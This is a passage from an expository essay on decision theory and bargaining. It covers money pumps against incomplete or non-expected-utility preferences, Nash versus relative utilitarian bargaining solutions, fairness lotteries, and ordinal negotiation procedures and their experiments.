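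However, the table also supports Wentworth's suspicion. Each of the three plans that the Caprice Rule permits is the best plan under some weighted average of u1 and u2. Swapping in either case, for example, is best if u1 has a weight between about 49.4% and 50%. If Ana can also choose among plans at random, then in any set of plans, a plan that no other beats is best under some weighting. Within one series of trades that she foresees, a careful Ana therefore acts like someone who has settled on weights. However, nothing fixes her weights beforehand, and she may use others in an unrelated negotiation.

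Wentworth objects that real agents rarely know which trades are coming, and that small decision trees are a poor model of the world. Thornley later became less convinced that one can assume advance knowledge when predicting how advanced artificial agents will behave. But closing a gap does not always help under uncertainty. Suppose Ana must choose between X and Y, and afterwards the employer will offer either a sweetened X to someone who chose Y or a sweetened Y to someone who chose X. If the two offers are equally likely, she has a 50% chance of missing an improvement whichever she chooses. If the offer of a sweetened X has a probability of 60%, always choosing Y reduces this chance to 40%.

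Wentworth also observes that the agent in Thornley's examples is at best indifferent between keeping the gaps in its preferences and closing them. Thornley concedes that an agent may have no reason to preserve a gap, since closing it leads only to choices the agent already finds acceptable. Ana can therefore avoid a sure loss without complete preferences, but she may not object to completing them.

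### Alice and Bob's fallback plan

Preferences that violate independence are easier to exploit. Alice and Bob prefer Boston to Atlanta if those are their only options, but they choose Atlanta as their fallback when Bob has an 80% chance of a job in California. A critic can try to turn this into a Dutch book, a set of trades that guarantees a loss. If the job falls through, someone offers to let them switch to Boston for a penny. If they accept, they have paid for a fallback they could have chosen for free.

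The couple could foresee that offer, so in a stronger version a broker asks for money earlier, as in Gustafsson's pump for independence. The broker offers to make the Atlanta plan binding for a fee. If they refuse and the job falls through, the broker will offer them Boston, and they will accept because they prefer it. Refusing to pay therefore makes Boston their fallback. With the illustrative utilities from earlier, they would give up as much as 0.04 of each spouse's expected utility to bind the plan, since that would leave a product of 0.80 × 0.24 = 0.192, the same as with Boston. But they could have kept the plan for free by refusing both offers.

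Garrabrant replies that the couple would not switch to Boston, because they would stick to the policy they chose. He thinks that even if they had never discussed the fallback, they should follow the policy they would have chosen if they had thought about it in advance.

This requires more of them than Thornley's policy requires of Ana, who only has to choose between options she does not rank. Gustafsson's objections to the other forms of resolute choice apply here. If the couple still prefer Boston once the job has fallen through, going to Atlanta means acting against their preference. If adopting the plan changed their preferences, they escaped the pump only by giving up the preferences the pump was meant to discredit. And if the plan made switching impossible, the power to bind themselves is an extra option that someone could charge them for.

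They might say that they care about keeping the plan for its own sake, so "Atlanta as agreed" is a different outcome from "Atlanta". Gustafsson thinks caring about this is irrational, because the lost chance is a sunk cost. That argument seems inadequate when two people are involved. Alice may have agreed to California partly because Atlanta was the fallback, and switching to Boston would take away what she got in return. The argument is more persuasive for one person with conflicting wishes, who has made no promise to anyone else.

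### A plan that is worse for every party

Moral philosophers have found a related problem with ex-ante prioritarianism, which ranks risky options by adding up a function of each person's expected well-being. The function gives extra weight to people who expect less. If it is the logarithm, the ranking is the same as the Nash product's with equal weights and the disagreement point at 0, so the problem also applies to geometric rationality.

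Suppose a fair coin will determine what the employer offers Ana. If it lands heads, she can choose between X and Z, and if it lands tails, between Y and Z. If Ana is geometrically rational and waits for the coin, she will choose Z either way, because it has the larger product, so she expects 0.5 under both functions. If she took X on heads and Y on tails, she would expect 0.55 under both.

She has violated the sequential ex-ante Pareto principle, under which nobody should follow a plan if another feasible plan gives every party a higher expectation. Any function that favours the worse off, not just the logarithm, has this problem, because it will sometimes reject a trade in which one party gains slightly more than another loses. If a coin decides which party gains and which loses, both have a higher expectation if they agree beforehand to accept such trades. Averaging with fixed weights avoids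 the problem. At even odds, Ana would take X on heads and Y on tails, because each has a higher average than Z.

Before the coin lands, a geometrically rational Ana would give up as much as 0.05 under each function to commit herself to X on heads and Y on tails. She could instead be resolute and keep to that plan without giving anything up. But if the coin lands heads, she must take X, which gives her wish for free time a score of only 0.1, when Z would give both wishes 0.5. No uncertainty remains at that point, so taking X conflicts with the idea that the worse-off party should have priority.

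A resolute person also has to decide from what point in time to judge her plans. If she judges them from her first choice in life, two people who each make one of the decisions may start from different points and together choose a plan that is worse for both. If she judges them from the beginning of time, some of the people affected might never have existed, and it is unclear what well-being they could expect. Garrabrant's couple face a version of this question. If they count Bob's lost chance at California, they need a reason not to count every lucky or unlucky chance that either of them had before they met.

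### Which arguments presuppose completeness

Someone with gaps could hope that the case against other unusual preferences collapses once completeness goes. Thornley suggests this when he writes that Gustafsson's arguments for the other vNM axioms depend on completeness. This is true of the full axioms, but several of the arguments work without it:

| Target of Gustafsson's argument | Does the argument assume completeness? |
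|---|---|
| Cycles of strict preference | No |
| Preferential gaps | No |
| Allais choices | No |
| Preferring A to B, but a mixture of B and C to the same mixture of A and C | No |
| Any violation of independence | Yes |
| Any violation of transitivity | Yes |
| Any violation of continuity | Yes |

Gustafsson offers only what he calls almost a money-pump argument for continuity. The exploiter collects a fixed fee but accepts an arbitrarily small chance of having to give something up.

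His argument against the Allais choices shows why completeness is unnecessary there. The person in the earlier example makes both Allais choices because of how she weights probabilities. Suppose a fair coin decides which of two options she holds. Heads gives her a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Tails gives her a 34% chance of $2,400. After heads, she would pay $1 to swap her option for a sure $2,400. After tails, she would pay $1 to swap it for a 33% chance of $2,500.

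With or without these swaps, her overall chances are 16.5% for $2,500, 50% for $2,400 and 33.5% for nothing. She can foresee that she will pay $1 for no benefit, so she would pay 50 cents before the coin lands to avoid the later offers. The exploiter uses only the two Allais preferences and her preference for losing less money, so the pump would work even if her other preferences had gaps.

The full independence axiom also rules out other patterns, such as preferring A to B but having no preference between a mixture of A with C and the same mixture of B with C. Gustafsson excludes this pattern by appealing to completeness, so his argument here is only as strong as his argument against incomplete preferences.

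Ana's choice of decision rule therefore matters more than whether she has gaps. With expected multi-utility preferences and Thornley's policy, she is safe from exploitation. If she uses maximin, she prefers Z to X, but also prefers an even chance of X or Y to an even chance of Z or Y. Suppose she holds the even chance of X or Y and knows that if she gets X, she can exchange it for Z. She would make that exchange, so her lowest expected score before the flip is 0.3 instead of 0.55. She would therefore give up as much as 0.25 of that score beforehand to prevent the exchange.

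People who use maximin because they do not know the probabilities face a similar problem. Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money Pumps for Agents Who Are Ambiguity Averse or Ambiguity Seeking*, argue that, under very general conditions, a money pump can exploit anyone whose choices are sensitive to ambiguity, whether they avoid unknown probabilities or seek them out. The standard example of such choices uses an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people prefer betting on red to betting on black, but prefer betting on "black or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow". As in the Allais choices, the preference reverses when a prize that both bets share changes.

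Someone whose preferences have gaps may still have a reason to give up independence. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that, if the gaps cover a rich enough range of outcomes, independence conflicts with an axiom called Negative Dominance. This axiom allows a person to prefer one lottery to another only if she prefers some prize in the first to some prize in the second. Ana would violate it if she preferred a coin flip between X and Y to getting Z for certain. If she keeps the axiom and drops independence, she can still avoid the pump that caught Alice and Bob. That pump works only on someone whose preference between two options reverses when each is mixed with a third, and Ana can leave the mixtures unranked instead.

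## Whether it can be rational to prefer a coin flip to every sure deal

Someone with a vNM utility function may be willing to toss a coin between two options, but she never prefers the toss to both of them. She values the toss at the average of the two options' utilities, which can't be higher than both.

The Nash solution breaks this rule. Suppose an arbitrator must give an indivisible item to one of two people who want it equally. If the arbitrator simply gives it to one of them, the other gains nothing and the product of their gains is 0. If the arbitrator tosses a coin, each has an expected gain of 0.5 and the product is 0.25. Money-pump arguments concern what someone who prefers the coin toss might lose, but Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, objects to the preference itself.

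### No benefit from randomising

Peitler calls a bargaining solution rational if, for every set of feasible deals, someone with vNM preferences could have the chosen deals as her favourites. This implies an axiom that he calls no benefit of randomisation: a deal that is in the solution when lotteries are unavailable must still be in it when they become available. If S is the set of feasible utility pairs, conv S is the same set with all lotteries added, and f picks out the solution, the axiom is

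f(S) ⊆ f(conv S).

Lotteries may add options that are equally good, but they may not displace the original choice.

Ana's contract provides a test if we treat u1 and u2 as the two parties, with no deal worth 0 to both. (The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution brings both parties equally close to their best deals.)

| Solution | Only the sure packages | With lotteries |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | Z | Coin flip between X and Y |
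| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Z | Coin flip between X and Y |
| Relative utilitarian | X or Y | X, Y or any lottery between them |

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both drop Z once Ana can toss a coin, so both violate the axiom. Peitler's proof uses a similar case. Suppose the feasible deals are all the pairs of utilities between 0 and 1 in which at least one party gets no more than x, where x is below 1. Without lotteries, the Nash solution consists of (1, x) and (x, 1), and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is (x, x). With lotteries, the efficient deals form a straight line from (1, x) to (x, 1). Both solutions then select only its midpoint, where each party gets (1 + x)/2, and drop the deals they selected without lotteries.

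Nash's own theory always allows lotteries, so this axiom places no constraint on it. The conflict with vNM preferences arises even with lotteries, so a defender can't remove it by saying that Nash never meant his solution for cases without them. Someone with vNM preferences either prefers one end of the line between X and Y or is indifferent along its whole length, so the midpoint can't be her only favourite.

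### The relative utilitarian solution

Peitler proves that exactly one solution satisfies no benefit of randomisation together with Pareto optimality, scale invariance and three further conditions:

- Convexity: when lotteries are available, any lottery between two chosen deals is also in the solution.
- Weak symmetry: if swapping the parties leaves the set of feasible deals unchanged, it leaves the solution unchanged too.
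- Weak contraction independence: if some deals drop out but at least one chosen deal remains, the remaining chosen deals are the new solution, provided that each party's best feasible utility has not changed.

This is the relative utilitarian solution. With disagreement at 0, and with m1 and m2 as the highest utilities the parties could get from any feasible deal, it maximises

u1/m1 + u2/m2.

For Ana, m1 and m2 are both 1, so X and Y each score 1.1 and Z scores 1.0. The result is the same as averaging her two columns at even odds.

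Ana's numbers also serve to show how the proof works:

1. Start with X, Y, no deal and the two pairs (1, 0) and (0, 1). Only X and Y are Pareto optimal, and the set is symmetric, so both are in the solution.
2. Add lotteries. X and Y stay in the solution because randomising brings no benefit, and convexity adds every lottery between them. These are all the efficient deals, and their utilities all add up to 1.1.
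3. Take any other set of deals in which each party's best utility is 1 and the highest total is 1.1. It fits inside the set from step 2, so by weak contraction independence its solution consists of the deals with a total of 1.1.
4. The same argument works for any other highest total, and scale invariance extends it to parties whose best utilities are not 1.

The Nash solution satisfies all of these conditions except no benefit of randomisation, so a defender of Nash can accept the others.

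The relative utilitarian solution maximizes a sum, which often produces ties. If two risk-neutral people divide a dollar, every division that uses up the whole dollar has the same sum, even one that gives everything to one person. The Nash solution is an even split, but the relative utilitarian solution needs a further rule to choose a division, even in this familiar problem.

Peitler also designs a negotiation for an arbitrator who does not know the parties' utilities. Each party proposes a deal and states how good it is for everyone, as a fraction of that person's best deal. If there are two different proposals, the one with the higher total is tested. Each party in turn can accept it or take a gamble that gives them their favourite deal with a probability equal to the fraction stated for them, and otherwise no deal. If the proposer states 0.7 for someone to whom the deal is worth 0.6,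 that person will choose the gamble. The parties therefore gain nothing by exaggerating, and in equilibrium they agree on a relative utilitarian deal. However, they need to know one another's utilities, which is a demanding requirement because people may not know even their own.

### Harsanyi's theorem and Diamond's objection

Economists had argued about coin flips long before, because of a theorem John Harsanyi published in 1955. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain it in terms of someone who ranks prospects for a group. Suppose that this ranking and each member's own ranking satisfy the vNM axioms. Suppose also that a prospect is at least as good for the group if it is at least as good for every member, and better if it is also better for someone (the ex-ante Pareto principle). The group's utility is then a weighted sum of the members'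 utilities.

In their example, Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and both like coconuts least. The main steps are as follows:

1. Consider two ways of using a coin. In the first, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives both a coconut. In the second, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry.
2. Each person has the same chances in both cases, so by the Pareto principle the two gambles are equally good.
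3. Set the group's utility at 0 when both get coconuts. The first gamble is worth half the utility of satisfying both people. The second is worth half the utility of satisfying only Ann plus half the utility of satisfying only Bob. Satisfying both must therefore be worth the sum of satisfying each alone.
4. If Bob gets a coconut whatever happens, the Pareto principle makes the group's ranking follow Ann's, so the value of satisfying her is a fixed multiple of her utility. The same is true of Bob.

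Mongin (1994) states a version that requires only that the group be indifferent whenever every member is. The weights in that version need not be positive.

The theorem applies to Ana. She accepts that the coin flip is better than Z, because it is better under both functions. If she satisfies the vNM axioms, the flip can't be better than both X and Y, so at least one of them must be better than Z. To keep Z as her favourite sure package, she has to give up either the axioms or the principle that she should prefer whatever is better under both functions.

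Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the size of the weights, whereas Peitler's fixes them by symmetry and by each party's best feasible deal. Peitler's theorem also assumes less about the group's attitude to risk, since it requires only two consequences of the vNM axioms: no benefit of randomisation, and convexity.

Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, rejected the assumption that a group's ranking should satisfy the vNM axioms. Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, illustrate the objection with a hospital that has one donated kidney and two patients whose need, expected benefit and waiting time are equal. The hospital can toss a coin or give the kidney to one of them outright.

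| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | First patient | Second patient |
| Give it outright | First patient | First patient |

The two options have the same result if the coin lands heads, and different but equally good results if it lands tails. The principle of state dominance says that two options are equally good if their outcomes are equally good however the uncertainty turns out, so it implies that these two are equally good. Many people still think the hospital should toss the coin, because that gives the second patient a chance.

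A concern for equal outcomes does not explain this judgement. Harsanyi's theorem is compatible with such a concern, because vNM utility need not be proportional to well-being. In Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's example, utility is the square root of well-being. Two people with 5 units each then have a total utility of about 4.5, while one person with 10 and another with 0 have a total of about 3.2, so the equal distribution is better. But with one kidney, the outcome is just as unequal whichever patient gets it, so only their chances can be made equal.

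The square-root example also raises the question of what the relative utilitarian sum measures. Broome's *Lessons from economics* quotes the economist Kenneth Arrow's complaint that using vNM utilities for social choices would let "the tastes of individuals for gambling" govern the distribution of income. Harsanyi thought that vNM utilities show how important things are to people. Broome replies that they are defined to represent preferences about risk, and that connecting them with well-being requires more argument. The Nash product has the same problem, so the objection does not favour either side.

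### Three explanations of the coin's appeal

Peitler accepts that tossing a coin for an indivisible item seems right, but thinks that this is because of things the theory sets aside. He gives three explanations:

- People care about procedures. Losing a public coin toss may be less painful than being passed over, and winning may be more pleasant if the other person had a chance.
- A coin is the obvious way to break a tie. An arbitrator who is indifferent between two recipients can toss one without preferring the toss.
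- A coin prevents a biased arbitrator from giving the item to a favourite.

Under the first explanation, a coin toss can be the best option even for an expected-utility maximiser. Suppose the item is worth 1 to someone who wins it in a public toss and 0.95 to someone who is given it directly, and that not getting it is worth 0.05 after a toss and 0 otherwise. The toss then yields an expected total of 1.05, compared with 0.95 for giving the item directly. To exclude this effect, Peitler supposes that the arbitrator tosses the coin in secret.

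He then supposes that nobody cares about procedures, the arbitrator is unbiased, and the only randomising device destroys the item with probability c before choosing a recipient fairly. Under the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, the arbitrator should use the device for any c below 1, even if there is a 99% chance that nobody gets the item. Under the relative utilitarian solution, the arbitrator should not use the device if there is any risk of destroying the item.

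Ana's case is less extreme. If her employer withdrew Z, the coin flip would have a higher Nash product than X or Y even if it carried a 42% risk of her losing the job. With that risk included, her expected score from the coin flip would be about 0.32 under each function, while X gives her 1 under one function and 0.1 under the other.

This is a strong objection to the Nash product, but someone can value a fair chance without valuing it so highly. An arbitrator who added up the square roots of the parties' expected utilities would accept up to a 50% risk of destroying the item. Using the power 0.9 instead of the square root would lower the limit to about 7%. Broome (1998) takes a position of this kind in *Kamm on fairness* when he discusses whether to save one person or five. He argues that tossing a coin is the only fair procedure, but that one should save the five anyway because the greater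 good outweighs the unfairness.

Peitler also cites the American Arbitration Association, which reports that its arbitrators decide clearly for one party in over 94.5% of cases. This shows they rarely split the difference, but it is weak evidence about coin flips, since one side presumably has the better claim in most disputes.

Scott Garrabrant's example of a married couple is harder for Peitler to explain. When Alice and Bob choose Atlanta as their fallback in case Bob doesn't get the job in California, they are not breaking a tie or guarding against a biased arbitrator, and nobody set up the job offer as a fair procedure. Their plan makes sense only if having had a chance at the job benefits Bob even when he doesn't get it. Peitler assumes that only final outcomes matter, which makes a lost chance worth nothing to Bob.

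The three explanations don't fit Ana either. Her two utility functions are not people who could watch a coin toss or suspect an arbitrator of bias, and if she prefers Z to both X and Y, she has no tie between Z and the others to break. But Diamond's argument is also weaker in her case, because nobody can complain to Ana that they never had a chance, as the second patient can complain to the hospital.

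### Counting the chance as part of the outcome

A common reply to Diamond, which Bradley and Stefánsson attribute to Broome, is to describe the outcomes more fully. "The first patient gets the kidney after a fair lottery" and "the first patient gets the kidney without one" would then be different outcomes, and the outcome with the lottery could be better. The hospital can then prefer the coin flip without violating state dominance, and Harsanyi's sum can include the harm of unfair treatment.

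Peitler could accept this for a public toss, since the patients know how the hospital treated them. The disagreement is about a secret toss. On Diamond's view, a secret toss still matters because the loser had a fair chance. Including that chance in the description of the outcome makes the preference formally consistent with the vNM axioms, but gives someone who cares only about where the kidney goes no reason to share that preference.

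Bradley and Stefánsson propose instead that a chance of a good is itself a good, with diminishing marginal value. If a 50% chance of the kidney is worth 0.6 of a kidney to each patient, tossing the coin produces a total of 1.2, while giving the kidney away outright produces 1. A planner who only adds up benefits would then toss the coin. In support, they argue that diminishing value would also explain why people prefer betting on known probabilities to betting on unknown ones. They add that a chance may be good for someone even if that person does not care about it.

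Under this proposal, the patients' valuations violate expected utility even if the planner only adds them up, because on a vNM scale a 50% chance of the kidney is worth exactly half as much as the kidney. Other departures from expected utility favour giving the kidney away outright. If the patients weight a probability p as p², like the cautious party in the dollar example, a 50% chance is worth only a quarter as much as the kidney to each, and the toss produces a total of 0.5 rather than 1.

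Bradley and Stefánsson prove a more general result for people who share the same attitude to risk. If the ex-ante Pareto principle holds, a lottery is better than giving the good to one person outright exactly when the planner is more averse to inequality than the people are to risk. Suppose that $100 can go to either Ann or Bob, and that each finds an even chance of it as good as a sure $45. Tossing a coin is better than giving either of them the money outright if the planner thinks that one having $100 and the other nothing is as good as both having $40, and worse if the planner's figure is $48.

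Anyone who prefers the coin also has to say what should happen after it lands. If a toss was better than giving the item to either person, why not toss again? Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, discuss this puzzle, which they trace to Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*. Suppose that heads gives the item to the first person, the coin lands heads, and the arbitrator tosses again. The second person's overall chance is now three quarters and the first person's only one quarter, so the second toss destroys the equality that the first one created. (If the arbitrator repeated every toss, whoever won, nobody would ever get the item.)

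Under this answer, if outcomes include only who has the item, the arbitrator must honour the first toss because of a chance that no longer exists, and so must give up the principle that choices should depend only on what can still happen. The arbitrator can keep the principle by including past chances in the outcomes, but then anyone applying it needs to know the history of each case as well as the options that remain.

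### Deals that matter although nobody chooses them

The relative utilitarian solution has a different drawback, which is that it can depend on deals that are not chosen. In the table, a deal's score is the sum of the parties' utilities, each divided by that party's best feasible utility.

| Deal | Party 1 | Party 2 | Score without R | Score with R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | **1.25** |
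| Q | 0.6 | 1 | **1.6** | 1.1 |
| R | 0 | 2 | – | 1 |

With only P and Q available, the relative utilitarian solution is Q. Adding R doubles party 2's best feasible utility, which halves the weight on party 2's gains and changes the solution to P. Among these sure deals, the Nash solution is Q with or without R, since the products are 0.5 for P, 0.6 for Q and 0 for R. The reversal remains when lotteries are allowed. If R gives party 2 only 1.5, no lottery between P and R beats Q, but adding R still moves the relative utilitarian solution from Q to P.

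Party 2's utility falls from 1 to 0.5 because a deal that would have suited it very well became possible. Party 1 could exploit this by proposing R, much as Ana's employer could use the night-shift package when she rescaled her own utility functions. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution also depends on each party's best deal, but with lotteries available, adding R raises party 2's utility under that solution from about 0.78 to 1.14.

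Peitler defends the dependence by arguing that vNM utilities have no absolute size. The parties' best feasible deals provide a common scale, so a change in those deals may change how the others are assessed. He requires the solution to fit some vNM preference for each set of deals, but that preference may differ from set to set. This may be acceptable for an arbitrator who settles unrelated disputes one at a time. It is less attractive for someone like Ana, whose ranking of two packages could change when her employer mentioned a third.

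The dependence disappears if the parties' utilities already share a meaningful unit. If one person would pay $100 for an item and another would pay $50, an arbitrator can give it to the first without asking what their best deals are. Peitler shows that this utilitarian solution, which adds up the utilities without rescaling them, satisfies Nash's full contraction independence, though it is not scale invariant.

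| Solution | No benefit of randomisation | Scale invariance | Full contraction independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | No | Yes | Yes |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | No | Yes | No |
| Relative utilitarian | Yes | Yes | No |
| Utilitarian | Yes | No | Yes |

No solution can satisfy all three if it also meets Peitler's conditions of convexity, Pareto optimality and weak symmetry. Anyone who keeps the Nash product must accept that a coin toss can be worth paying for even when nobody sees it. The only alternatives are to let unchosen deals affect the result or to find a common unit for the parties' gains. Ana had no such unit for pay and free time, so if she treats her two functions as parties and refuses to pay for a coin toss, her choice may depend on which other packages the employer offers.

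## How well bargainers do with only rankings or partial preferences

Many negotiators can rank the offers in front of them but cannot say what gamble they would take to get a better one. How much they lose as a result depends on why they can't. If a party has a utility function that nobody has written down, it may get a worse deal than it would have if the function were known, and asking it more questions can reduce the loss. If it has no utility function, that comparison is impossible, and one can only ask whether another deal would have been better according to the preferences it does have. Almost all the tests described below measure the loss from not knowing a utility function that exists.

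### Why two parties need more than rankings

Shapley (1967), in *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, published in 1969, showed that when two parties bargain over a continuous range of deals, no reasonable solution can depend only on how they rank sure deals. Kıbrıs demonstrates this with the tariff negotiation, where the candidate's utility is t, the Union's is 1 − t, and both get 0 if they fail to agree.

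If the candidate's utility is instead √t and the Union's is 1 − √t, both sides rank tariffs exactly as before, and their utilities still add up to 1 at every tariff. The set of possible utility pairs therefore does not change. A rule that depends only on this set must give the same pair of utilities both times. But if the rule also depends only on rankings, it must give the same tariff both times.

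Suppose the rule first chooses a tariff of 1/4, which gives the candidate 1/4 and the Union 3/4. On the new scales, those utilities correspond to a tariff of 1/16, so the rule is inconsistent. The same happens with every tariff except 0 and 1. The only feasible rules left give one side everything it wants or always end the talks without a deal. Safra and Samet (2004), in *An ordinal solution to bargaining problems with many players*, also mention an infeasible rule that gives both sides their best outcome at once.

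The argument does not involve gambles, and *Utility comparison and the theory of games* notes that it doesn't rule out some kinds of utility that carry more information than a ranking but less than a vNM function. The argument does assume that a rule may use only utilities. A mediator who also considers the tariff itself could recommend 1/2. The ordinal-Nash solution avoids the problem by using the parties' preferences over gambles between a deal and breakdown.

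With three parties, rankings can be enough. If two people divide a dollar, any change to the first person's scale can be offset by a change to the second person's, so that their utilities still add up to 1. But with three people, any change to the scales that keeps a share of nothing at 0 makes the total differ from 1 for some division.

Shapley also found a solution for three parties, which Safra and Samet explain as a repeated construction. It starts with the parties' payoffs at disagreement. Each step finds three new payoffs such that, if any two parties receive theirs, the third is left with exactly its old payoff. The new payoffs are then the starting point for the next step. When the parties divide a dollar, the first step gives each 1/2, which adds up to more than a dollar. The following steps give 1/4, 3/8 and 5/16, converging to 1/3. With two parties, the same procedure alternates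 forever between 1 each and 0 each.

This procedure doesn't require a utility function, because each step depends only on which deals leave a party exactly as well off as before. With four or more parties, several sets of payoffs may meet this condition at each step. Safra and Samet take each party's lowest payoff among these sets when the starting point is feasible and can be improved for everyone, and the highest when the starting point is infeasible. *A non-cooperative approach to the ordinal Shapley-Shubik rule* (Vidal-Puga, 2015) shows that when three parties make offers to one another in pairs, the outcome approaches Shapley's solution as they get more time to agree.

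Kıbrıs (2012) shows that no rule based only on rankings satisfies all three of Nash's other axioms in general. Shapley's three-party solution satisfies only a weaker version of contraction independence, which the paper uses in place of the original axiom.

### A mediator who asks only for directions

Gupta, Karabag and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities*, consider a mediator who knows only which way each party would most like to change the current proposal. The intended parties are people, or language models acting for them, who know what they want but can't put a number on every outcome or would rather keep the numbers private.

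They first prove that such a mediator cannot always find the Nash or the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. In their example, two parties choose a number x between 0 and 1. The first party's cost is x², the second's is (x − 1)², and disagreement costs each of them 1. Both solutions are x = 1/2. If the first party's cost is x⁴ instead, the Nash solution moves to about 0.60 and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution to about 0.62. But the first party still wants to move towards 0 and the second towards 1, so the mediator gets the same answers in both cases and recommends the same number.

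Gupta and colleagues therefore propose a new solution, which the mediator finds as follows:

1. Find out each party's favourite deal.
2. Start from any deal and ask each party in which direction it would most like to move.
3. Represent each answer as an arrow of length 1, and multiply it by the distance from the current deal to that party's favourite.
4. Add up the arrows, take a small step in the resulting direction, and return to step 2. Stop when the arrows cancel out.

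Step 3 needs the distances because they make the party that is further from its favourite pull harder. If the mediator in the example starts at 0.2 and multiplies the combined arrow by 0.25 at each step, she moves to 0.35, then 0.425, then 0.4625, and so on towards 1/2. Without the distances, the two parties would pull equally hard in opposite directions, and she would stay wherever she started.

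With two parties, the arrows cancel out only if they point in opposite directions and have the same length. The solution is then a deal that is equally far from both parties' favourites and that no small change would improve for both. This solution avoids Shapley's result because it uses distances between the deals themselves.

The drawback of this choice is that someone has to decide how to measure those distances. In the tariff case, the mediator recommends a tariff of 1/2. If she records the square of the tariff instead, she recommends a tariff of about 0.71, whose square is 1/2. The mediator no longer has to compare units of utility, but in a job negotiation she has to compare a day of holiday with a euro of salary, and her answer could depend on whether the contract states holidays in days or weeks.

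A party can gain by lying about its favourite deal, but not by exaggerating how strongly it feels, since only directions count. Suppose the candidate likes a tariff of 0.8 best and the Union likes 0 best. If both are honest, the result is 0.4. If the candidate claims to like 1 best, the result is 0.5, which it prefers.

Gupta and colleagues show that if the procedure settles on a deal, no small change to that deal can benefit every party. They also give conditions under which it will settle from any starting point. Each party's cost must rise at least as fast as some quadratic function as the deal moves away from its favourite, and the slope must not change too abruptly. The steps must shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite, but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite, as with steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on.

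The published proof of convergence has a gap. It requires an inequality to hold for movements in all directions, but establishes it only for movements along a party's preferred direction and at right angles to it. If a party's cost is x² + 100y², the inequality fails at the point (1, 0.03) for some directions in between. The conclusion may still be true, and it clearly holds in the example with a single number.

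In the first of two experiments, ten simulated agents had to agree on where each should stand on a plane. Each wanted to be near the centre, close to its own group and further from the other. The Nash solution, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and the new method all produced reasonable arrangements. Squaring one group's costs while keeping their signs leaves that group's rankings unchanged, but it shifted the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky arrangements in that group's favour. The new method's arrangement stayed balanced. This confirms what the theory predicts, but it is only one example, judged by looking at the arrangements.

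The second experiment was closer to a real negotiation, because the mediator had to work out the directions from comparisons. Ten simulated investors shared a portfolio of 5, 10, 20 or 50 stocks. They differed in their tolerance for risk and in how much price history they used, from five days to eight years. The researchers ran 100 random scenarios for each number of stocks. At every step, the mediator asked each investor to compare between 1 and 10,000 pairs of portfolios.

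The error was the distance between the final portfolio and the one that exact directions would have produced, divided by the starting portfolio's distance from that target. The median error stayed below 1 even when the mediator asked fewer questions per step than there were stocks. This is a weak standard, since a portfolio that had moved only a twentieth of the way to the target would meet it. The method also asks far more questions than a person would answer. Each run could last 1,000 steps, so ten questions per step could mean 10,000 questions for each investor.

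These simulated investors all had utility functions, which the researchers wrote and hid from the mediator. The method also requires each party to have a single favourite deal and to be able to compare any two deals. Someone like Ana, who prefers one deal to another only when two utility functions agree, may have no single direction to report.

### Negotiating from two rankings

Shapley's result requires a continuous range of deals. Kıbrıs notes that when only a few deals are possible, many rules can work from rankings alone. For example, *Relative Benefit Equilibrating Bargaining Solution* (Radzvilas, 2017) proposes a rule that balances the parties' relative gains, measured by rankings.

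*Negotiation strategies for agents with ordinal preferences* (Hazon, Erlich and colleagues, 2024) studies the economist Nejat Anbarci's procedure for two parties who both prefer any deal to none. The parties take turns proposing a deal, and neither may repeat an earlier proposal. If they reject all the possible deals but one, they must accept the last. With seven possible deals, each party can reject three proposals, so each can guarantee itself one of its top four.

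If both parties know both rankings, each should propose a deal in the bottom half of both rankings, if there is one, and otherwise the deal the other party likes least. Each should accept a proposal only if it is at least as good as what they would get by continuing. When both play this way, they reject every deal before the last one.

That last deal is always a compromise that a mediator could find by reading down the two rankings at the same pace until some deal has appeared in both. Sometimes two deals do so at once, and the result can then depend on who makes the first proposal.

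A party that knows nothing about the other's ranking can protect itself by proposing and accepting only deals in the top half of its own ranking. If no deal is in the bottom half of both rankings, two parties that do this will reach the same result as two parties with full information.

Hazon and colleagues tested the procedure on 150 people, mostly computer science students, who had to choose one of seven cities for a company retreat. The researchers assigned the rankings, which ranged from identical to opposite across ten cases, and showed each participant both sides' rankings. One hundred people negotiated in pairs, and the other fifty negotiated with a program that followed the recommended strategy. After the researchers removed those with very fast or very slow responses, between 39 and 50 negotiations remained for each case in each group.

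| | People with people | People with the program |
|---|---|---|
| Cases where the predicted city was the most common result | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Average number of proposals | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| Responses that matched the strategy | Over 60% in every case | Over 83% in every case |
| Proposals that matched the strategy | Under 20% in every case | Over 35% in 8 of 10 cases |

People often found the predicted compromise without using the predicted strategy. They seem to have spotted it and proposed it early, instead of working through the bad options first. In one case, 40 of 49 pairs agreed on the same city.

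People could safely take such shortcuts with each other, but doing so against the program could leave them with a worse outcome. In one case, 30 of 46 human pairs agreed on Buenos Aires, the predicted result. Of the 47 people who faced the program, only 10 got Buenos Aires and 29 got London, the program's top-ranked city. In seven of the ten cases, the program did better than people in the same role, by 0.3 to 1.1 places in the ranking. In the other three, the difference was not statistically significant.

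The people and the program had the same information, so these losses came from poor tactics. The study does not show how much anyone lost by using rankings instead of utilities, because the researchers supplied rankings without utilities.

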